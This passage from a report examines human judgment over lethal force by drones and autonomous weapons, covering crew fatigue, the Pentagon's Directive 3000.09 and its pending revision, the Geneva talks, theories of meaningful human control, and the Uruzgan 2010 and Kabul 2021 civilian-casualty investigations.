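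Treatment shouldn't be the only response. An operator may feel guilty because a strike went wrong, and a commander who sees only a medical problem could miss what may be the first report of a civilian death.

### Tired crews and short staffing

In Chappelle's earlier stress surveys, RPA operators mainly blamed long hours, changing shifts and too few people, rather than combat. A Reaper can keep a road under surveillance all night, so crews have to work nights, often for weeks at a stretch before moving to a different schedule. Unlike troops abroad, they also go home to families who keep daytime hours.

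Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed Predator crews again after a squadron changed its shift pattern to reduce fatigue, and reported in 2008 that fatigue had not improved significantly. Nearly 40 percent of the crew members rated themselves moderately or highly likely to fall asleep in the control station while operating an armed aircraft. The sample was small and the surveys are old, but even a much lower figure would be alarming because the job requires crews to stay alert.

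Accident records show less fatigue than this would suggest. Air Force investigators have linked only about 4 percent of the service's mishaps to fatigue, although these account for 18 percent of the total cost. More than half of the fatigue-related mishaps happened between one and seven in the morning, and they were more common in remotely piloted aircraft than in most other kinds of flying. The 4 percent figure is probably too low. Fatigue leaves no physical evidence, only a slow reaction, so investigators have to rely on the duty roster and what the pilot is willing to admit.

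The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has traced the long hours largely to staffing. Its 2014 report, *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots*, found that the Air Force was operating below its own best ratio of crews to patrols and had set no minimum. Air Force guidance warned that low ratios harm flight safety. Keeping one aircraft on station all week takes 168 hours of flying. Ten pilots would each fly 16.8 of those hours, but they also need time for briefings, training, leave and the flights that take the next aircraft out. With six pilots, each would fly 28 hours, and training is usually cut first.

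In 2020 the auditors reported that the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets. It had adopted a policy of giving RPA units regular periods away from combat, as other units get after a deployment, but was not tracking whether it was recruiting and keeping enough people to make the policy work.

At Kanoya in 2023, low staffing left the shift without a dedicated operations supervisor, so the pilot also filled that role. U.S. Air Force investigators found no evidence that this contributed to the crash, and the crew were less than two hours into a six-hour shift. But a supervisor is one of the people who might ask a crew whether they are ready for another link failure, and this crew had no separate supervisor to do so.

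When crews use force, fatigue can make both crew members' checks less reliable at once. If a pilot and a sensor operator each miss one wrong identification in ten and check independently, both will miss the same one only once in 100. If fatigue doubles each person's miss rate, both will miss it four times in 100. The real figure is worse, because two people working the same night shift are also likely to be tired at the same moments. The written procedure doesn't reflect this decline, since two trained people still confirm every target.

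The Reaper fleet is shrinking. Even before the losses over Iran, the Air Force expected it to fall from around 230 aircraft to about 190 in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Fewer aircraft could mean more crews for each patrol, and automatic landing frees some of the people who used to deploy with the launch teams. Whether crews get more rest depends on commanders, who could instead use the spare people to fly more patrols.

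## The rules on human judgment over the use of force

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy on how to design, test and approve weapons. A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator both confirm a target before firing, but the directive does not cover how rested they must be or how long they must look. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The directive binds the armed services but is not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in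 Congress.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. How much of the other work software does makes little difference.

| Category | What the weapon does | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator can intervene and stop it | Human on the loop |
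| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself once activated, whether or not anybody can stop it | None, since it includes the row above |

The equivalents come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which treats them as approximate. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, while the 2023 text has only "operator". Dropping "human" makes no practical difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

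The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. A system that finds every target and waits for the operator's click before attacking is therefore semi-autonomous, however briefly the operator looks before clicking.

The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Crews must use procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen target. A missile that mistakenly locks on to a bus parked beside the target is still a semi-autonomous weapon.

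An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere in a circle of more than 500 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for individual tanks, they are arguably no longer attacking the group that a person selected, and the directive does not settle the point.

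### Three cases

A Reaper missile shot is the easiest of the three to classify and needs no senior review. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser guidance as an example, so it does not cover a missile that follows the sensor operator's laser spot. But it does cover the Reaper itself, as an armed platform that people operate remotely. Human Rights Watch (2023) classes such drones as semi-autonomous, which fits because the crew chooses each target.

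A CCA that fires on an operator's order could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the order. If the order is "attack that radar truck" or "attack those four aircraft", the operator has selected the targets and the CCA is semi-autonomous. If the order is "attack any missile launcher in the valley", the operator has specified only a class of target, so the CCA would select the targets itself and would count as autonomous. The Air Force's pledge that a person will approve CCA weapon releases keeps the aircraft semi-autonomous only if each approval is for a particular target or group of targets.

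The directive also requires senior review for weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The deciding factor is how the service intends to use the weapon, which may be well short of what it can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone but wait for an operator's decision in practice. Commanders may not switch such a weapon to autonomous use without approval. An outsider could not tell which category the aircraft was in by looking at it.

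An aircraft that picks its own targets is autonomous, even if a commander has limited it to a set area and to listed types of target. Giving a supervisor an abort button makes it operator-supervised, but it still needs senior review if it is meant to attack.

The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging "materiel", meaning equipment. A CCA that shot down a missile heading towards it would therefore not need senior review, as long as its pilot could still call it off. This is looser than the Air Force papers that require human consent for any use of weapons. A missile is plainly equipment, but it is unclear whether the exemption extends to an enemy fighter with a person inside.

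The 2023 text also dropped the rule, repeated by the Air Force in 2015, that a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link may engage only targets an operator has already selected. The definitions have much the same effect, since a CCA that chose new targets after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon. But designers now have to infer this, and because jamming is likely, it would be better to state the rule explicitly.

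### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

The standard does not require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and never see the vehicles that the weapon hits. The standard also applies to the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if the person using it approves everything without looking. A separate clause requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, and a careless approval would breach that clause.

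The rules on displays are more specific. The interface must show the system's status and which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and it must include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the technology and its data sources. These rules cover much of what researchers call transparency, but the directive does not require the display to show how uncertain a target label is.

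The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and that training must cover what the autonomy cannot do, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. Existing job analyses contain little on these limits, so whoever writes the CCA course will have almost no material to work from.

Before fielding, testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The services must keep checking it after software changes and be able to reprogram it quickly. These measures should provide "sufficient confidence", but the directive sets no numerical threshold for it.

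A calculation shows how demanding a figure could be. Suppose the Air Force wanted 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 would hit something unintended. If it ran n independent, representative tests without a single error, it would need:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

No air force is likely to fly 3,000 test attacks with each version of the software, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. The directive recommends simulation for checking software changes, but a simulator contains only the enemy tricks that somebody thought to include.

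### Senior review

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time, along with the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

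The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles (crewed or uncrewed) against equipment such as missiles, or autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. These weapons still go through the ordinary purchasing process, including legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

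An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule suits a missile that stays the same for ten years, but a CCA might get new software every few months, and somebody will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial. If the programme office decides, it has an incentive to say no to avoid another review.

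Outsiders cannot easily check how well these rules work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review after the 2023 rewrite. The directive does not ban fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security infers from it that the US does not currently authorise them, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly stated this.

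### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The signing followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its model Claude. Experts who spoke to Freedberg (2026) for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* had no doubt that the dispute shaped the memorandum.

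The memorandum leaves the content of the new directive largely open. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum neither mentions human judgment nor requires the Pentagon to drop the phrase.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, still treated the update as pending, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a revised text. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. Until a revised text is public, the 2023 directive is the only public guide to the rules.

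One far-reaching proposal for the update, from CSIS, would have the Pentagon treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would address a weakness in the present definitions, under which software that draws up a target list is not obviously a weapon, even if the people who approve the list contribute very little.

Congress may also write its own version. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The draft would put the Pentagon's review process and the "appropriate levels" standard into law and require that weapons:

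- allow a human operator to supervise and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The committee would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Otherwise, it largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

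The records are probably the most useful part of the draft. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use them to see what the software had detected and why it had chosen the target, and near misses would show up in them before anybody died. The requirement for supervision is harder to apply when an enemy has jammed a CCA's link. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

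These provisions were still a committee draft in the summer, and it is unclear how far they have advanced since. They become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

American targeting doctrine has reportedly changed as well, though the details come from two Russian outlets and call for some caution. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) credits Bloomberg, which had examined internal Pentagon documents. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from Russian state media, describes a doctrine under which people initiate actions now, but AI could later initiate them under human control. The speed of future wars and opponents' progress in AI might make that change necessary. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the changes to the doctrine followed several years of study.

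If the accounts are accurate, American planners expect to move humans from in the loop to on the loop for at least some targeting. The doctrine would not by itself authorise anyone to field an autonomous weapon, because the directive's review still applies.

### Britain and the talks in Geneva

Britain uses different wording. The November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the British defence ministry's rules on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of the standards of Australia's allies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. In its broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the ministry promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand.

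An aircraft that picks its own targets within a set area could comply under the second option, which helps explain UNA-UK's complaint that the phrase is loose. The American phrase is no clearer, but the directive at least ties it to a published list of weapons that need high-level approval.

The law of war applies whichever phrase a country prefers. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. The Cove treats the national standards as closely related, differing mainly in procedure, training and record-keeping. An Australian commander using an ally's targeting software could still apply the ally's procedure while answering to Australian law.

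Governments have been trying to agree on common rules in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A provisional draft by the convention's expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters. The aircraft with a set area would therefore count, as it does under the American directive.

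According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a later draft would prohibit such weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, with specific measures for applying them, and set requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

The main difficulty has been deciding when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation in which the Dutch chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. The draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", looks like a compromise that combines the American "judgment", the British "context-appropriate" and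 the campaigners' "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still arguing over the phrase's meaning in September 2025, when 42 states delivered a joint statement. According to The Cove, those states back meaningful human control.

The experts' chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within two years. *'Killer robots'* (2026), published by The News International, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

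The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Some observers and former officers want to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Talks elsewhere could produce stricter rules sooner, but the countries that build most of the weapons might not sign.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaigning group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. The government had already promised to keep weapons under human control, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that meant. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, explained that control had to be meaningful because a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without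 understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to make the idea usable in 2015. Both knew the American policy from the inside, as Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and Horowitz later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon. They proposed that people have meaningful control if:

- they make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
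- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have been trained to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre also warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard that most existing weapons would fail. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often could not see what their bombs would hit. The warning is fair when applied to definitions, since states would not accept a rule that accidentally banned every homing missile, but it is a poor reason to accept wartime bombing accuracy today.

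All three conditions allow a person to decide in advance. An officer who sends an aircraft to attack radars in an empty desert for ten minutes could meet them, but one who sends it over a town for a day probably could not know enough about what it would encounter there.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, gave a more abstract account in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for an automated system.

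Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander orders a CCA to destroy a radar but would never order the strike with a school bus beside it. If the aircraft cannot detect the bus, or detects it and attacks anyway, it fails to track the commander's reasons.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The Cove describes a commander who must answer for the recommendations of software that they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. That commander is legally responsible, but the tracing condition is not met if nobody else involved in the software's design or use understands it either.

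This account separates control from having a person approve each strike. If a pilot approves the strike on the radar from a picture that does not show the bus, the system fails the tracking condition despite the pilot's approval. An aircraft that reliably broke off whenever a civilian vehicle came near could come closer to meeting the condition, even with no human in the loop.

Tracking is very hard to verify because nobody can list all the reasons a decent commander might have for holding fire. A test can include buses, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, but the real mission may involve a wedding. People handle such surprises imperfectly, but they do not need each one to be listed in advance. This seems a good reason to keep a person close to the decision wherever the surroundings are hard to predict.

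### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Critics argue that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a rule. Just Security describes it as no clearer than the American standard. Two governments could accept the phrase, with one requiring a person to approve every target and the other letting an aircraft find and attack targets on its own for a day, and neither would clearly be in breach.

However, law often relies on broad standards. Soldiers already have to judge what a reasonable commander would do, and courts narrow the meaning of such standards case by case. That process works badly for autonomous weapons if governments keep the cases secret. A better reply is that parts of the standard can be made specific enough for an inspector to check, especially whether the person had enough time, enough information and the authority to refuse.

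Time is the simplest. Suppose a proper check of a target takes five minutes and, as the fan-out experiments suggest, people do worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. One person can then check about eight targets an hour. If the software sends 30, the person has at most two minutes for each. An inspector could find this in the logs without needing a theory of control. A scenario in The Cove gives a commander 90 seconds to authorise a strike, including 30 for the legal adviser. That would be too short for a proper check unless other people had done most of the checking beforehand.

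An inspector could check the information by reconstructing what was on the screen and comparing it with what the decision required. The Cove proposes that the legal adviser ask whether the evidence identifies a lawful target independently of the AI. It also suggests flagging recommendations that come from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin, and requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes. The record of target-selection logic proposed in the Senate draft would make such inspections much easier.

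Authority to refuse is harder to see in a log, since a person who never refuses may have received only good recommendations. A service could test for it by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. If a commander rejected 12 out of 20, the true rate of catching errors would probably lie between 36 and 81 percent, so the service would need many more trials to judge whether the check works. It should also look at what happens to people who refuse.

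Governments would still have to argue about how much time and information is enough to pass these checks. The checks also do not guarantee good judgment, because an operator with enough of both can still accept the computer's recommendation without questioning it. But it is much easier to debate whether an operator needs two minutes or five than to debate what "meaningful" means.

These rules need some adapting for an aircraft that picks its own targets, because its commander approves an area instead of a vehicle. The length of the permission matters a great deal. If 300 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 for a missile launcher, a ten-minute permission exposes 50 vehicles and leads to an average of 0.05 wrongful attacks, while a six-hour permission exposes 1,800 and leads to an average of 1.8.

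## Investigations of strikes that killed civilians

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the people behind an attack had enough time, information and authority to stop it. They can learn much more when a strike goes badly wrong and the military questions everyone involved. Two American cases are especially useful. In Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010, helicopters fired on three vehicles that a Predator crew had been watching. In Kabul in 2021, a Reaper crew both watched the target and fired on it. In both cases, people watched the target for hours and still mistook civilians for the enemy.

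### Who has to agree to a strike

The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft seldom chooses its own targets. In the Afghan war, somebody had to make a positive identification before a strike, which the American rules of engagement defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one (quoted in Holder, 2021, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*). For a planned strike, staff also prepared a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the likely harm to civilians. Military lawyers in the larger operations centres could advise on both.

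If troops on the ground were under threat, their commander decided whether to attack. An attack controller with the commander then sent the aircraft a "nine-line" brief, which included the target's description and the position of friendly troops, and cleared it to fire. The aircrew were the last check, since everyone in the chain has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. When a Predator crew prepared to fire, an off-duty pilot also joined them as a safety observer and helped with the rules of engagement.

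To attack a named person on a target list, the ground commander needed clearance from the air operations centre. The controller in Uruzgan told investigators that he would have had to refuse an order to clear such a strike without the centre's clearance, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the Army's file. Self-defence against an "imminent" threat needed only the ground commander's decision, and under the rules imminent did "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Calling a target an imminent threat therefore removed a layer of approval, and the definition made this fairly easy to justify.

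### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about three in the morning, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. To the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving south in the dark. Three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

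The troops decided early that the vehicles were hostile. At 04:55 the controller called them "bad" and said they would have to work on getting enough to attack. About twenty minutes later, the commander's declared intent was to destroy the vehicles and the people in them, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The gunship's crew could not confirm any weapons, so they suggested that a Predator with a better camera take a look.

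The Predator's crew was in Nevada. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew's mission intelligence coordinator read the messages aloud, and the pilot radioed some of them to the controller on the ground. The controller told the commander, who was also on the ground, and neither man could see the video.

Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the crew's recorded conversations, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained through a freedom of information request. Together with the Army's file, they show how reports changed on the way:

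| Time | What people reported | What the next people heard |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34–05:36 | Crew and analysts: one man with a possible rifle | Command post in Kandahar: 43 to 55 people, positively identified, in two groups carrying weapons |
| 05:36–05:38 | Analysts: at least one child, then two children | Controller: "two possible children" |
| 05:45–06:30 | Ground force: a precautionary request for air support | Helicopter crews: troops already in contact with the enemy, and trucks with heavy weapons |
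| 07:10 | Analysts: the vehicles are too far away to be flanking the troops | Controller: nothing |
| 07:38–07:40 | Analysts: two possible children | Controller: one adolescent |

The pilot later explained that the crew added "possible" when they were unsure of an analyst's call. This turned the analysts' observation into the crew's opinion of it. The change in the last row took about two minutes. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed about 12, and the analysts agreed and cut the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that people's wording changed during those two minutes although nothing on the ground had.

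The source of the "heavy weapons" claim is unclear. A report made before anyone had spotted the three vehicles mentioned such weapons among fighters coming from the south, so someone may have treated the two groups as one.

### Evidence that could only point one way

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. When the camera showed no rifles, the Predator pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the convoy stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took it as a sign that the men were Taliban. At about 06:50 two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the controller came to see this turn as an attempt to outflank the troops. Investigators later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he answered, "travelled north".

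Evidence should change a belief only as far as it is likelier under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if fighters) / P(evidence if civilians)

Devout Muslims pray at dawn whether or not they are planning an attack, so the prayers should have barely changed the crew's estimate that these were fighters. Seeing no weapons should have lowered it. Suppose the crew had started with odds of 4 to 1 that these were fighters, and expected to have spotted a weapon by then in 60 percent of armed groups and no unarmed ones. Seeing none would have reduced the odds to 4 × 0.4, or 1.6 to 1, and the probability from 80 to about 62 percent. Because the crew attributed the lack of visible weapons to the group's clothes, their confidence did not fall.

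The crew and the analysts later wrongly reported rifles. Holder argues that the Americans were so busy looking for what the rules required (weapons, adult men, hostile movement) that they never seriously asked who the passengers were. The crew talked of positively identifying "weapons", although the rules applied "positive identification" to the target as a whole. Holder doesn't claim that anyone knowingly killed civilians, and accepts that one case cannot show how common this pattern is. But the pattern is worrying for any procedure built on a checklist, because a crew that wants to fire can work through the list looking for evidence that satisfies each item.

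### A lawyer's advice that never reached the troops

At the special operations command post in Kandahar, the senior officers slept through the night while a captain who had been in the job for three weeks monitored the mission. The captain who took over at 07:35 was unsure about the rules and fetched the lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 08:00. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. The answer was 12.8 kilometres, and the distance was growing.

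Cowan saw nothing in the video that indicated hostile intent. He also took the reports of children more seriously than the crew had, because he thought anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. He advised a show of force, and his commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

Petit was also under pressure to attack. Colonel Gus Benton, his superior at Bagram, had called him at 08:20, believing that the vehicles were closing on Khod. When an investigator later pointed out that an icon on the video showed them heading southwest, Benton said he had missed it.

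The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. They were 12.8 kilometres away, so even in a straight line they would have had to average 38 kilometres an hour to arrive in 20 minutes. For most of the night they had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour on the mountain tracks. They had sped up by then, but one helicopter pilot's estimate of about three hours seems much more realistic.

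The commander knew nothing of the plan to stop and search the vehicles. He says he reported between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to clear an attack, but the surviving record of his reports before the strike ends at 06:50. The captain in Kandahar insists that he would have stopped the attack. Reaching the commander was slow because Kandahar had to send a chat message to Nevada, the pilot had to radio the controller, and the commander then had to switch on a satellite phone.

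The controller cleared the helicopters at 08:43. Two minutes later, the Predator's sensor operator told the coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, Holder found from the interviews that typing "kill chain" into the chat room was an instruction to post only essential messages. This is a sensible way to avoid distraction, though it could also discourage somebody from raising a late doubt.

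The helicopters destroyed the vehicles at about 08:46. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23. Six minutes after the strike, someone reported women in the wreckage. The command posts then waited 12 hours to report probable civilian deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

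| Who could have stopped it | What they knew | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander and controller | Intercepted calls and the pilot's version of the video, but not the analysts' view that the vehicles were leaving | About three and a half hours |
| Predator pilot, by passing on doubts | The video and the analysts' messages | About three and a half hours |
| Analysts | Reports of children, and from 07:10 the view that this was no flanking move, but they had no radio link to the troops | About an hour and a half after that message |
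| Petit and Cowan in Kandahar | The distance and the lack of hostile intent, but apparently not that an attack was about to happen | About 40 minutes for Cowan, less for Petit |
| Helicopter crews | That troops they knew were in danger; they had no access to the Predator's video | Over two hours in the air or waiting, but only minutes at the target |

The people who doubted the threat had no direct way to stop the attack, and few of their doubts reached anyone who could. The woman in charge of the analysts was also a civilian contractor, which surprised the Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011).

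### How the investigators divided the blame

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision, and badly defined terms. He found that the attack complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a directive on avoiding civilian deaths. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He also accepted McHale's advice to drop the term "military-age male", which had led people to treat any man as a fighter.

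A second investigation, by Air Force Brigadier General Robert Otto, blamed the crew less. Otto thought that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting the convoy's position and direction and leaving the commander to interpret them. That view is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which the pilot reported "definite tactical movement", an interpretation, at 05:12, within minutes of finding the vehicles. Two hours later, the crew did not pass on the analysts' contrary interpretation.

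Otto still had a point about proportion. Holder warns that the transcript includes everything the Predator crew said and heard, but includes other people only when they spoke to the crew by radio. Readers naturally blame the people whose ugly remarks they can read. McHale's team conducted 57 interviews, and many of the important decisions were made in rooms from which no recording has been published.

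### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike came in the last days of the American evacuation, shortly after a suicide bombing at the airport. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell in Qatar, looking for further attackers, mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for one of them. The military followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and fired a missile at it. Ahmadi and nine members of his family died. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war.

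The Pentagon at first defended the strike. In a briefing carried by CNN (2021) the next day, a general cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had held a bomb. On 17 September the military admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. Officials had therefore kept their mistaken belief after the strike, and it had shaped how they interpreted the aftermath.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case from outside the chain of command. His team questioned 29 people under oath. Said found no violation of law, and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He recommended no disciplinary action. The Pentagon has classified the full report, so the list of people who could have stopped this strike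 is much rougher than for Uruzgan:

- The people making the decision had hours of surveillance and a stream of warnings about attacks on the airport. They sincerely believed that the car was an imminent threat.
- Support staff could perhaps have raised more doubts if the two groups had communicated better during the operation. Said thought that this might still not have prevented the strike, as The Truth International reports.
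- Anyone watching the video closely had a last chance two minutes before launch, when there was evidence of a child at the site, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The strike team missed it.

Said stressed that he had weeks to study what the team had to assess in hours. That is a fair caution against judging the team in hindsight, especially over a detail that reviewers found by looking for it. But eight hours is a long time to follow one car. In a statement published by the ACLU, a representative of Ahmadi's employer asked how the military could have watched him all day without working out who he was or why he had stopped at an American aid group's office.

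The team's sincerity is also weak evidence of how good the checks were. Confirmation bias produces sincere beliefs, and a team whose members share such a belief will feel no need to slow down.

Said recommended adding someone to strike teams to challenge the others' conclusions, sharing more information during operations, and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike. The first idea is promising, but the analysts in Uruzgan had done some of this without being asked, and the crew disregarded them. The person in this role probably needs to speak directly to whoever approves the strike and have the authority to delay it.

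Adding more of the usual observers would help less. The unit in Florida doubled its staff on the night of the Uruzgan attack, but the extra people watched the same blurred video, and the analysts still reported rifles that were not there.

### What automation would have changed

One reading of these cases is that better automation might prevent such errors, since having people in the loop did not. Several of the failures in Uruzgan involved jobs that computers do well. Without having to recognise a Taliban fighter, software could have shown the ground commander the increasing distance to the vehicles as a line on a map, delivered the analysts' messages to him word for word, and told Kandahar as soon as the controller cleared the helicopters.

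Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar argument from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He recalls a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

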